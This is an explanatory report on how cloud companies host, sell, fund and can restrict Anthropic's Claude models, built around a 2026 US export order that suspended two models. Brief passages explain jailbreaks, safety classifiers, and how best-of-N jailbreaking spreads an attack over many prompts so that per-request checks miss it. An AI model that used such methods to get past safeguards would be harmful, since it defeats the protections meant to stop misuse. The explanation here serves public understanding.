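# Cloud providers and access to frontier AI models: how a hosting partner can set off or carry government action against a developer

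## How frontier models reach users through cloud companies

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide. The order came within days of a report on the models by researchers at Amazon, which owned part of Anthropic, rented it computers, sold its models and built competing ones.

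Amazon holds this position because of its cloud business. Cloud providers rent out computing power at very large scale, and the most important here are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, need that power to train their models and to answer users around the clock. Few developers own enough machines for both, so most rent them, and the companies they rent from have often also become their shareholders and sales agents.

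### What a customer gets

Training a language model produces model weights, a very long list of numbers that determines how the model responds to any input. Weights can be copied like any other file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish their weights so that others can do this. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private and offers Claude as a hosted model, which means the weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud provider controls. Users send text to those servers over the internet and receive text back.

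A developer can switch off a hosted model for everyone at once, because customers can only send it queries and never hold the weights. It could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. Any other company through which customers reach the model can also switch it off, at least for the customers it serves.

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with breaking into a computer network. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, such as writing a single kind of attack code, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of behaviours and is much more serious. Developers also add safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the ones they flag as dangerous. A jailbreak then has to get past the classifier as well as the model.

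Export controls, which predate cloud-hosted AI models, are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge may go abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department runs the system for items with both civilian and military uses, and its rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Lawmakers wrote such rules with machine parts, chips and technical drawings in mind. The rules fit hosted models awkwardly because users receive a model's answers but never its weights.

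### One request, two routes

An insurance company that wants Claude to summarise claims documents can use Anthropic's own API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another) or go through a cloud platform. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, lists Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as the main platforms. These are cloud marketplaces, where a cloud provider's customers find, use and pay for other companies' models.

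On the direct route, the insurer opens an account with Anthropic and accepts its terms, so the contract is between those two companies. The insurer's software sends a document to the API. Anthropic checks the account, screens the request and passes it to a running copy of the model. That copy usually runs on chips and in data centres owned by cloud providers, as Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic decides how to use the capacity it rents. In the prospectus for its share sale, it describes managing Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips "as a single, fungible pool" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). Once the model has produced the summary, Anthropic returns it to the insurer, counts the tokens (the fragments of words in which developers measure use) and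 sends the bill.

Now suppose the insurer already keeps its records on AWS. It has an Amazon contract, an approved budget and security permissions, and its staff can choose Claude from the Bedrock catalogue. The document goes to an address that Amazon runs. Amazon checks the insurer's account, passes the request to a copy of Claude on its own servers, and returns the answer.

The contract is less simple on this route because the insurer deals with two companies. It has an agreement with Amazon for the cloud service, but Anthropic also states in the prospectus that it will "establish direct contractual relationships with our customers" and pay each cloud provider a fee. The insurer still gets a single bill, from Amazon. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that the marketplaces as a group bill customers, collect the payments and send Anthropic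 what remains after fees.

Anthropic can have a direct contract with a customer and still have to wait for a cloud provider to pass on the customer's payment. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was owed $909 million by customers, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of it, up from 42% a year earlier. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, by 龙 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, relays these figures from a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus that Reuters obtained in September 2026. Anthropic also warned in the draft that a dispute or delay in collection could hurt its cash flow.

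Anthropic accepts this because the marketplaces bring customers. It told investors that the cloud companies' sales forces give it a reach into existing accounts that one organisation could hardly build alone. If the insurer uses the direct route, Anthropic can close the insurer's account, and Amazon could interfere only by taking away machines. On the marketplace route, Amazon can refuse the request itself.

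### Four roles in one company

Amazon sells Anthropic's Claude models, and it also invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and competes with it.

Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by 30 June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026): $8 billion in convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) between 2023 and 2025, and two $5 billion purchases of non-voting preferred stock in the second quarter of 2026. Before those two purchases, Amazon's holding was worth about $74 billion on paper, according to an April filing reported by Fortune (2026). That figure was based on a $380 billion valuation of Anthropic, and investors soon afterwards paid a price that implied a valuation of $965 billion. Amazon therefore has a lot to lose if a government shuts down Anthropic's best products.

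Amazon rents data-centre capacity and its own Trainium chips to Anthropic, under a commitment of at least $110 billion over ten years. It also sells Claude through Bedrock and trains its own AI models, which compete with Claude for some customers.

Google and Microsoft hold the same four roles in different proportions. The investment figures below come from reporting by EconoTimes and Rijo and from a Reuters list of backers, KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*.

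| Role | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | $18bn invested by mid-2026 | Up to $40bn committed | Up to $5bn agreed in November 2025 |
| Supplier | AWS, Trainium chips | Google Cloud, TPU chips | Azure |
| Distributor | Bedrock | Vertex AI | Foundry |
| Competitor | Own models | Gemini | Own models |

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) named Google and Microsoft among seven companies that bought further non-voting shares alongside the public offering. Shortly before trading began, the company projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of its stock and Google 13.7%, both generally without voting rights. The projection assumed a price of $74 a share, but the final price was $83, so the actual percentages may differ a little.

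Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". They are customers because they also buy Claude for their own use. Anthropic warned that conflicts of interest could affect its access to computing power. It added that a cloud provider that distributes Claude can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, and could take them into account when it allocates machines or decides which models to promote, as 龙 reports.

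### How much of the revenue passes through the marketplaces

The marketplaces brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives the revenue totals up to June, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports $17 billion for July to September. The last column is each total multiplied by the marketplaces' share.

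| Period | Total revenue | Share through marketplaces | Sales through marketplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41m | 11% | about $4.5m |
| 2024 | $386m | 32% | about $124m |
| 2025 | $4.59bn | 47% | about $2.15bn |
| January–June 2026 | $16.29bn | 48% | about $7.8bn |
| January–September 2026 | about $33.3bn | 44% | about $14.6bn |

The cloud marketplaces' share of revenue has started to fall. If they supplied 48% in the first half of 2026 and 44% over the first nine months, they must have supplied only about 40% in the third quarter. Revenue through the marketplaces is still growing fast in dollars, and was almost seven times as high in those nine months as in all of 2025.

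Reuters calculated from the draft prospectus that Anthropic made about $2.16 billion in sales through Amazon and Google in 2025 and paid about $351 million in fees on them, or 16 cents of every dollar. The sales figure is consistent with 47% of $4.585 billion, which is $2.15 billion. The fee is less certain because it is Reuters' own estimate, and Anthropic reports these payments within a broader line for sales, marketing and partner costs. The 16-cent figure is also an average across two companies that may charge different rates.

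At that average, when the insurer pays Amazon $100 for Bedrock, Amazon keeps $16 and Anthropic receives $84. Anthropic nevertheless records $100 of revenue and $16 of cost, a method that Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* calls permissible under US accounting rules. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, has told its investors and staff that the practice inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic responds that it is the principal in the sale because it sets the price and delivers the service. The dispute matters for comparing the two companies but hardly changes how much Anthropic depends on the marketplaces. Without the fees, their share of its 2025 revenue would be about 43% instead of 47%.

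Amazon, Google and Microsoft also appear to earn far more from renting machines to Anthropic than from fees for selling Claude. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its models in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. Marketplace fees for the same months would be about $1.25 billion if the 2025 rate still applied. Not all of the $12.1 billion in spending went to the three cloud companies, but the total is nearly ten times the estimated fees.

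The share of Anthropic's sales made through cloud marketplaces overstates what it would lose if the clouds stopped selling its models. Some customers would buy directly from Anthropic instead, and a customer dropped by one marketplace could try another. But the share also understates how much Anthropic depends on cloud companies, because the models it sells directly also run largely on rented machines.

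### Three ways a cloud provider can affect access

A cloud provider can decide on its own to restrict a model. It can remove Claude from its marketplace, offer it only in certain regions or to certain customers, or close a single account. These restrictions apply only to the provider's own service, so an insurer that lost Claude on Bedrock could sign up with Anthropic directly. Refusing to rent machines to Anthropic would do wider damage, because those machines also serve Anthropic's direct customers. Anthropic has spread its computing across several suppliers, which limits the damage any one of them could do.

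A cloud provider's staff may find a weakness in a model while testing it, or notice misuse on their own service, and tell officials. Officials, not the provider, then decide whether to restrict access. Their decision can bind the developer on every route at once, including the marketplaces of the provider's rivals. Amazon made such a report before the June 2026 order, whatever its researchers expected to follow from it.

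A cloud provider can also carry out or pass on a decision that a government has already made. Officials may send an order to the provider, send it to the developer and leave the provider to stop selling the model, or attach a condition to government contracts that the provider wants to keep. These conditions matter because the large cloud companies sell to the military. When the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026, marking it as a security risk in military procurement, these cloud companies had to consider their own contracts as well as Anthropic's.

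The same company can report a model to the government and, within a week, remove it from its marketplace because the government acted on the report. In every case, the insurer loses access to Claude. But if Amazon made the decision alone, the dispute is commercial, and Anthropic can argue from its contract or send the insurer to another provider. If the government made the decision, Amazon cannot restore access even if it wants to, and Anthropic has to persuade officials, obtain a licence or go to court.

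## The contract terms a cloud company holds over a developer

Two sets of contracts apply when the insurer uses Claude through Bedrock. The insurer has accepted Amazon's published standard terms, which let Amazon cut off an individual customer. Anthropic has privately negotiated agreements with Amazon on computing power, sales and investment, and a dispute under those could affect every customer Anthropic has.

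Some of the private terms became public in October 2026 with the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the prospectus's 33 exhibits. They include an investors' rights agreement and financing agreements with AWS, Google and the chip company Broadcom, but no cloud-hosting or marketplace agreement. Anthropic also blacked out many details, including the revenue targets that Google's funding depends on and the amounts of capacity that Amazon's depends on. Outsiders can therefore see fairly well what Anthropic owes its cloud partners, but not when a partner could stop serving Claude.

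### Use rules and suspension

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each publish an acceptable-use policy that bans certain uses of their cloud services, such as attacking other people's computers. A customer that chooses Claude must also accept Anthropic's usage rules. If a customer breaks the cloud provider's policy, the provider can suspend the customer's account.

Cloud providers differ in how quickly they can suspend a customer. Under the standard terms published in 2025, AWS could suspend a customer as soon as it gave notice if it judged that the customer's use was a security risk, could harm other customers or could expose AWS to legal liability. Google usually allowed 24 hours to fix a breach of its policy, but it could suspend service immediately to protect its systems or comply with the law. Microsoft promised to warn customers first except in urgent cases, and to suspend only as much of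 the service as necessary.

A cloud provider can use these rights quickly, but they mostly concern what the customer does. An insurer that uses Claude to summarise claims documents does not break a use policy when someone else finds a jailbreak in the model. To withdraw a model from all its customers, a provider would more likely rely on its right to change or discontinue a service, or on its agreement with the developer.

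AWS's standard terms also let it end a customer's agreement immediately to comply with the law or with a request from a government body. A request need not be a binding order, so AWS could act on informal pressure from officials. It could also end the agreement if an outside supplier stopped providing technology the service depended on.

### Termination

Suspension pauses a service, while termination ends the contract. AWS's standard terms let it end an ordinary customer's contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. Anthropic buys far more than an ordinary customer and has agreed to much firmer terms. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic can end its computing agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. Anthropic can also cancel parts of the Microsoft agreement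 if Microsoft never delivers the capacity.

This kind of exit is slow because Anthropic would have to identify a serious breach, give the supplier time to fix it, and probably defend its view in court or arbitration.

Less is public about when the cloud companies can end their contracts. Neither Zinner nor Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, gives the conditions for Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Amazon probably cannot end its agreement on 30 days' notice, because a ten-year supply agreement would then be worth little to Anthropic. Amazon may well have kept a right to suspend service for security reasons or to obey the law, as it does with ordinary customers.

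### Minimum spending

Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with AWS from May 2026 to April 2036. If it spends less, it must pay Amazon the difference, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. It has made similar commitments to Google and Microsoft, and a looser one to SpaceX.

| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Average per year | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
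| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | May 2026–April 2036 | $11.0bn | After a serious breach that Amazon fails to repair |
| Google | At least $121.3bn | April 2026–July 2033 | $16.5bn | After a serious breach that Google fails to repair |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | November 2026–mid-2033 | $6.7bn | After a similar breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | May 2026–2029 | About $37bn at full delivery | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

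The yearly averages for the three cloud companies come from Sean, and the SpaceX figure is twelve times the expected monthly bill. Late-October reports give a lower Google minimum of $114.5 billion, the figure in the first version of the prospectus.

The spending minimum makes it expensive for Anthropic to leave Amazon, though it does not let Amazon switch anything off. If Anthropic moved all its work to Google, it would still owe Amazon the $110 billion. Anthropic can therefore add suppliers as it grows, but it cannot easily replace one.

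Amazon also has something to lose, since Anthropic's commitment makes up about 19% of the AWS backlog, the work that customers have ordered and AWS has not yet delivered. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates from the two companies' filings that the commitment's yearly average equals only about 1.5% of Amazon's total revenue. Amazon could withstand a split far more easily than Anthropic could.

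### Exclusivity

An exclusive host has much more power than one of several, because a developer that loses its only host has nowhere to send its customers. Anthropic has no exclusive host. GIC (2026), a Singaporean fund that invested in Anthropic, published an announcement in which Anthropic describes Claude as the first frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds. Anthropic also calls AWS its "primary cloud provider and training partner", so Amazon has the leading role but not an exclusive one.

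OpenAI started from the opposite position. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI trained its models on Azure and served them from there. A business that wanted OpenAI's models through a cloud marketplace had to go to Microsoft. OpenAI's need for computers soon outgrew this arrangement, and the two companies loosened it in stages:

- In January 2025, Microsoft exchanged exclusivity over new computing capacity for a right of first refusal. OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business first, but could go elsewhere if Microsoft declined.
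- In October 2025, Microsoft gave up that right, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI's API stayed exclusive to Azure, with an exception for US national security customers.
- In April 2026, the companies agreed that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft remained the primary cloud partner and kept a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive.

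OpenAI still depended heavily on Microsoft after the first of these changes. In 2025, about 81% of its cost of revenue (the direct cost of providing its products) went to Microsoft, according to press reports on OpenAI's audited accounts cited by Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A developer that is free to use other clouds may still have most of its work on one, because data centres take years to build and moving a service takes time.

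Exclusivity also matters to a government that wants to restrict a model. While Azure was the only cloud selling OpenAI's models, officials could have stopped all sales of them through cloud marketplaces by persuading Microsoft alone. They would now have to persuade several companies, or go to OpenAI itself.

### Consultation and access to information

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. FTC staff published their findings a year later.

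FTC staff found that the cloud companies had obtained rights to be consulted on some of the developers' decisions, some rights of control, and some exclusivity. The strength of these rights varied by partnership. A right to be consulted lets the cloud company hear about a decision early and object, but does not by itself let the company block the decision. Staff also found that developers had agreed to spend a large part of the money they received on their investors' cloud services.

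The staff were concerned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and for other companies to get computing power and skilled engineers. They also found that a cloud partner could obtain sensitive technical and business information unavailable to its competitors. The report was a study, so it did not find that anyone had broken the law and did not change any contract.

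Since then, exclusivity has weakened and spending commitments have grown much larger. The FTC described developers that had to spend much of an investment with the investor, but Anthropic's commitment to AWS is now about six times the $18 billion Amazon had invested by mid-2026. More of the terms are now public because Anthropic had to describe its largest obligations when it sold shares.

As a distributor, Amazon sees prices and terms, and it also knows how much computing power Anthropic orders. As an investor, it may have a contractual right to financial reports. The terms governing what Amazon may do with confidential information are not public. Confidentiality clauses usually allow disclosures required by law, but it is less clear whether they allow a voluntary report to officials.

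Amazon's researchers do not need an investor's right to information to look for a jailbreak, because they can send prompts to Claude as any customer could. A contract could still limit what they test or whom they tell, but Anthropic could not prevent such discoveries just by sharing less with its partners.

### Rights attached to shares

Amazon owns a large part of Anthropic but has almost no say in running it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class N shares, which are held mainly by strategic business partners and carry no votes except where the law requires them. If Amazon sells its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally become ordinary voting shares.

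Voting shares would not give Amazon control either. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors.

Amazon's non-voting shares give it no way to elect a director to Anthropic's board, and Amazon said in March 2024, when it completed its first $4 billion investment, that it would not have a seat. Some reports nevertheless list Amazon as having one.

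The agreements limit Amazon's ownership to 12% and Google's to 14.99%. Zinner reports that each investor can waive its own limit, so the caps do little to protect Anthropic from a partner that wants to own more. Amazon's stake also seems to exceed its cap. Fortune reported estimates in the mid-to-high teens in June, and Anthropic projected 14.7% shortly before its shares began trading. Amazon may have waived the cap, or these figures may include loans that have not yet been converted into shares.

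Amazon is still owed $6.2 billion on those loans because converting that amount into shares would have taken it over 12%. When the loans fall due, Amazon can recover the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. It has little reason to do so, since it valued its right to the underlying shares at $146.2 billion at the end of September 2026.

Amazon and Google have also promised Anthropic money if it meets certain conditions. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion through 2030, less up to $10 billion for shares it bought alongside the public offering. Google can defer part of its money if Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months misses a target. A long government ban on Anthropic's best models could therefore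 delay this funding too.

### SpaceX's 90-day exit

Anthropic also rents computers from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, whose xAI unit builds competing AI models. Musk has promised not to sabotage Anthropic, according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026). Even if he keeps that promise, SpaceX's contracts will soon let it end the rentals without giving a reason.

*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms the two companies disclosed. Under the original deal, from May 2026, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month, and after three months either company could cancel on 90 days' notice. Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term. By October the companies had expanded the deal to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Neither can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under another. Either can then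 cancel on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could leave the first agreement by early April and the second by the end of May.

At full delivery, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year, slightly more than its average minimum payments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft combined. SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share sales, that it could easily find other customers because computing power for frontier AI is scarce. That scarcity would also make it hard for Anthropic to replace SpaceX within 90 days.

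Reports have also described a right for SpaceX to take its capacity back if Anthropic's AI harms people. The termination terms in Cape Fear Advisors' comparison include no such right. SpaceX argued that it did not have to file the full agreements, so they may contain clauses that neither company has described. If the right exists, a lot would depend on who decides what counts as harm. It would matter most before early 2027, when SpaceX becomes able to give 90 days' notice without showing any harm.

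### Do several partners protect a developer?

Having several partners protects Anthropic's sales best. If Amazon removed Claude from Bedrock, an insurer using it there would need a new contract and security review to use it elsewhere. That might take weeks, but the insurer would get the same model.

Lost computing power is harder to replace. Anthropic can move work between suppliers, but only if they have spare machines. When it announced its latest AWS agreement, Anthropic was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and run Claude. No other supplier could replace that many at short notice. If it lost them, Anthropic would probably have to ration Claude or delay training new models, though it could keep serving many of its customers.

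Extra partners do not help when a government order binds Anthropic. Under the June 2026 order, a customer who moved from Bedrock to Google Cloud would have found the same model restricted there. More partners may make an order slightly more likely, because more companies can test the model and report problems to their contacts in government.

Anthropic would also still have to pay its computing bills after an order against it. The order would not be a breach by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so it would not let Anthropic cancel under the terms that Zinner describes, although the unpublished exceptions might reduce what it owes. By contrast, many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or cancel with little or no notice, as Kahn reports, and in June 2026 Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come.

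Anthropic could survive a short interruption. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, and $69.8 billion of computing and infrastructure commitments due over the following year. Its share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A ban lasting years would be much more dangerous, because Anthropic owes minimum payments to Google and Microsoft until 2033 and to Amazon until 2036.

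## The technical controls a cloud company holds over a hosted model

When the insurer uses Claude through Bedrock, Amazon runs that copy of the model. If it bought Claude through Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic would run the model, although the charge would appear on a Microsoft bill. The company that runs a copy can stop it directly and is usually the one that can read suspicious prompts.

### Who runs each copy of Claude

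AWS divides its data centres into regions, such as Northern Virginia or Stockholm. In each region where Bedrock operates, Amazon keeps one deployment account for each developer whose models it sells. The Bedrock team owns and runs these accounts, and developers cannot enter them, according to AWS's *Data protection*. After Anthropic delivers a model, Amazon copies the software into the account and serves customers from there. Anthropic cannot see the logs, prompts or answers.

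Amazon holds a working copy of Claude that is closed to customers and to Anthropic. This reassures customers who do not want a developer reading their documents, but it also means Anthropic has to ask Amazon to switch the copy off.

AWS also sells Claude through a second product, Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic operates that service, while AWS handles sign-in and billing, as AWS (2026) explained when Fable 5 launched. An insurer could easily confuse the two products because it pays AWS for both.

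Google's arrangement resembles Bedrock's. Google sets usage limits, bills customers and governs data handling, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*.

Microsoft does less to run Anthropic's models. Its announcement of 29 June described Anthropic as the company that operates the inference (running the model to produce answers), processes the data and guarantees the level of service (Microsoft, 2026). Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported that customers can choose to run the model on Azure's machines or Anthropic's own infrastructure, but that Anthropic sells and operates it either way. Microsoft itself hosts some other developers' models in Foundry, and it is the data processor for those.

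| Route | Who runs the model | Who handles billing | Who keeps Fable 5 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic, mostly on rented machines | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Google Cloud | Google | Google | Google, with a setting for sharing with Anthropic |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Microsoft | Anthropic |

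Amazon can interfere with Anthropic's own API only by taking away machines, which would not single out Fable 5 because the same machines may also serve older models.

### Accounts, regions and shutdowns

A cloud provider that runs a model can admit customers one at a time. AWS opened Fable 5 to accounts gradually, depending on how much they already used Bedrock, and offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of vetted customers. According to Google Cloud's instructions, customers had to accept a safety addendum, answer questions about their company and its plans for the model, and turn on log sharing.

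Under the policy in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon can also suspend a customer's access to a single model or to all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the rules or does not reply when Amazon asks about possible misuse.

Regional controls determine where the computing happens. Fable 5 launched on Bedrock in Northern Virginia and Stockholm. A customer can keep requests inside one of those regions, let AWS route them within the United States or the European Union, or let AWS route them worldwide. Customers in Tokyo and São Paulo have only the worldwide option, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*.

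The processing region matters to companies with rules about where their data may go. Foundry offered Claude with worldwide or US processing but no European option, and InfoQ (2026) quoted a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, had forbidden its use for that reason. But choosing a region does little to keep particular people out, because someone in Brazil with access to an American company's account can send a request to a data center in Virginia.

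Cloud companies routinely shut down models. On 8 July 2026 Google announced that it would stop serving xAI's Grok 4.1 on 20 August. In its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Google Cloud warned customers that requests to the model would then return an error, and suggested newer versions. Customers had six weeks to move, whereas they had no notice with Fable 5.

### Who can see misuse

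Fable 5's safety classifiers check each request as it arrives, including on Bedrock. Some attacks are hard to recognise from a single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one gets through. The series looks suspicious even though any single version may look harmless.

Anthropic required all prompts and answers for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to be kept for 30 days, on every platform, from the models' launch on 9 June. Many business customers had previously used Claude with zero data retention, meaning nobody stores their prompts once the model has answered. They had to give up zero retention to use the new models.

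On Bedrock, the rule first appeared as a setting called "provider_data_share". Customers had to turn it on before they could use Fable 5, and AWS warned them that their data would then leave AWS's security boundary. Anthropic would keep the data for 30 days, and its staff could review it. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that prompts to every earlier model on Bedrock had stayed inside AWS. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that Amazon had given up its neutral position between customers and developers, which was the main reason to use Bedrock.

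By contrast, an early version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* told Bedrock customers that retained data would stay in AWS. AWS's *Data retention* now matches this and describes the sharing setting as a leftover that sends nothing to developers. Customers instead choose "aws_review", under which AWS keeps the data for up to 30 days and its own staff may read it. It is unclear whether Anthropic received any Bedrock prompts in the three days before the June order.

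Google's and Anthropic's accounts of Google Cloud differ in a similar way. Google tells customers that it keeps Fable 5 prompts for up to 30 days and that they must enable sharing with Anthropic so that Anthropic can monitor for abuse. Yet Anthropic still describes the retained data as staying in Google's cloud. Like AWS now, Google may be collecting a permission it does not use, or Anthropic may be leaving out the copies it receives.

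On Foundry, customers set retention separately for each Azure subscription, so a company that uses zero retention needs a second subscription for Fable 5. According to InfoQ, automatic safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic's safety reviewers even when the model runs on Azure.

Under the current rules, Amazon is the company most likely to notice someone misusing Fable 5 on Bedrock. Its systems scan all retained traffic, and its staff may read what the systems flag. Anthropic would probably learn of a slow attack there only if Amazon or the customer reported it. On Foundry, Anthropic can investigate itself. If an attacker split the work between Bedrock and Foundry, Amazon and Anthropic would each hold part of the evidence, and neither could see the whole pattern unless they compared records.

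Amazon can therefore know things about the use of Claude that Anthropic does not. However, the report that preceded the June order came from Amazon researchers' own prompts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The retention rule was unpopular with large customers, including Microsoft, which also sells the model. Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule, according to press reports cited on 10 June in PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. Anthropic then consulted more than 100 business customers. Many of them, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that required data retention, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

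Anthropic has since begun introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets eligible companies keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Some of them can use zero retention in the meantime, and on Bedrock that exemption runs until 31 December 2026. The 30-day rule remains the default for everyone else, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Live classifiers still check the exempt customers' requests, but nobody at Amazon or Anthropic can search a month of their past prompts for patterns.

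### Why nobody could check nationality

The June 2026 order applied to foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To obey it and keep the models running, Anthropic and the cloud providers would have had to know each user's nationality.

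Suppose the insurer is based in Ohio, has a small office in Toronto, and employs 300 claims handlers, 12 of whom are not US citizens. All the handlers use one claims program, which sends every document to Bedrock through the insurer's AWS account. Amazon has several clues about who is making each request, but none is conclusive.

| What Amazon can see | What it indicates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
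| Billing country | The insurer pays from the United States | Whether its staff are US citizens |
| Network address | Roughly where the request came from | Who sent it, and whether they are hiding their location |
| Company account | Which business is responsible | Which of its 300 handlers is asking |
| Access key | Which program sent the request | Who will read the answer |

The network address may not even distinguish Ohio from Toronto, because every request comes from Virginia if the claims program runs on a server there.

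Blocking foreign IP addresses would have let a French citizen working in Ohio keep access, in breach of the order, and needlessly cut off an American travelling in France. The second mistake would have cost some revenue and annoyed a customer, but the first could have put Anthropic in breach of export law.

A cloud provider normally knows little about its customers' individual users, as Google's more recent tools show. In November 2026, Google began letting companies attach an anonymised ID for each end user to requests for its Gemini and Veo models. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Google can then act against one abuser without affecting the rest of the customer's project. Without such an ID, Google may see only the project. Even with one, it would learn that two requests came from the same person, but not that person's nationality.

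Companies also build Claude into internal tools and into agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to look for foreign employees who could reach the models indirectly through such systems. For example, if an agent summarises claims overnight and a Canadian employee reads the results in the morning, the model runs without a user whose nationality anyone could check.

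With more time, the insurer could have checked its staff records, given the 288 US citizens separate logins and promised Amazon that nobody else would use the model. Anthropic could have asked individual subscribers for passports. Neither system existed when the government's letter, which took effect immediately, arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday. Anthropic could have asked users to declare their citizenship that evening, but it could not have verified their answers. It suspended both models for everyone, explaining afterwards that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

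Even a workable check would have been disruptive. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US deputy national cyber director, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that a broad restriction could split up security teams, which often include foreign engineers.

A list of approved organisations is much easier to enforce, because the organisations correspond to accounts that providers already manage. On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations (about 100, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026)).

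### How the models disappeared and came back

AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft all announced Fable 5 on 9 June, the day Anthropic released it. On 12 June AWS added a note to its announcement saying that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, citing the government's directive. AWS left Anthropic's older models running.

That note, which InfoQ reported, shows how the order reached Bedrock. The government wrote to Anthropic, Anthropic asked Amazon, and Amazon cut off its customers' access. According to an answer on Microsoft's support site, Anthropic was then hosting and running Claude on Foundry itself. It could therefore probably stop the models there without Microsoft's help.

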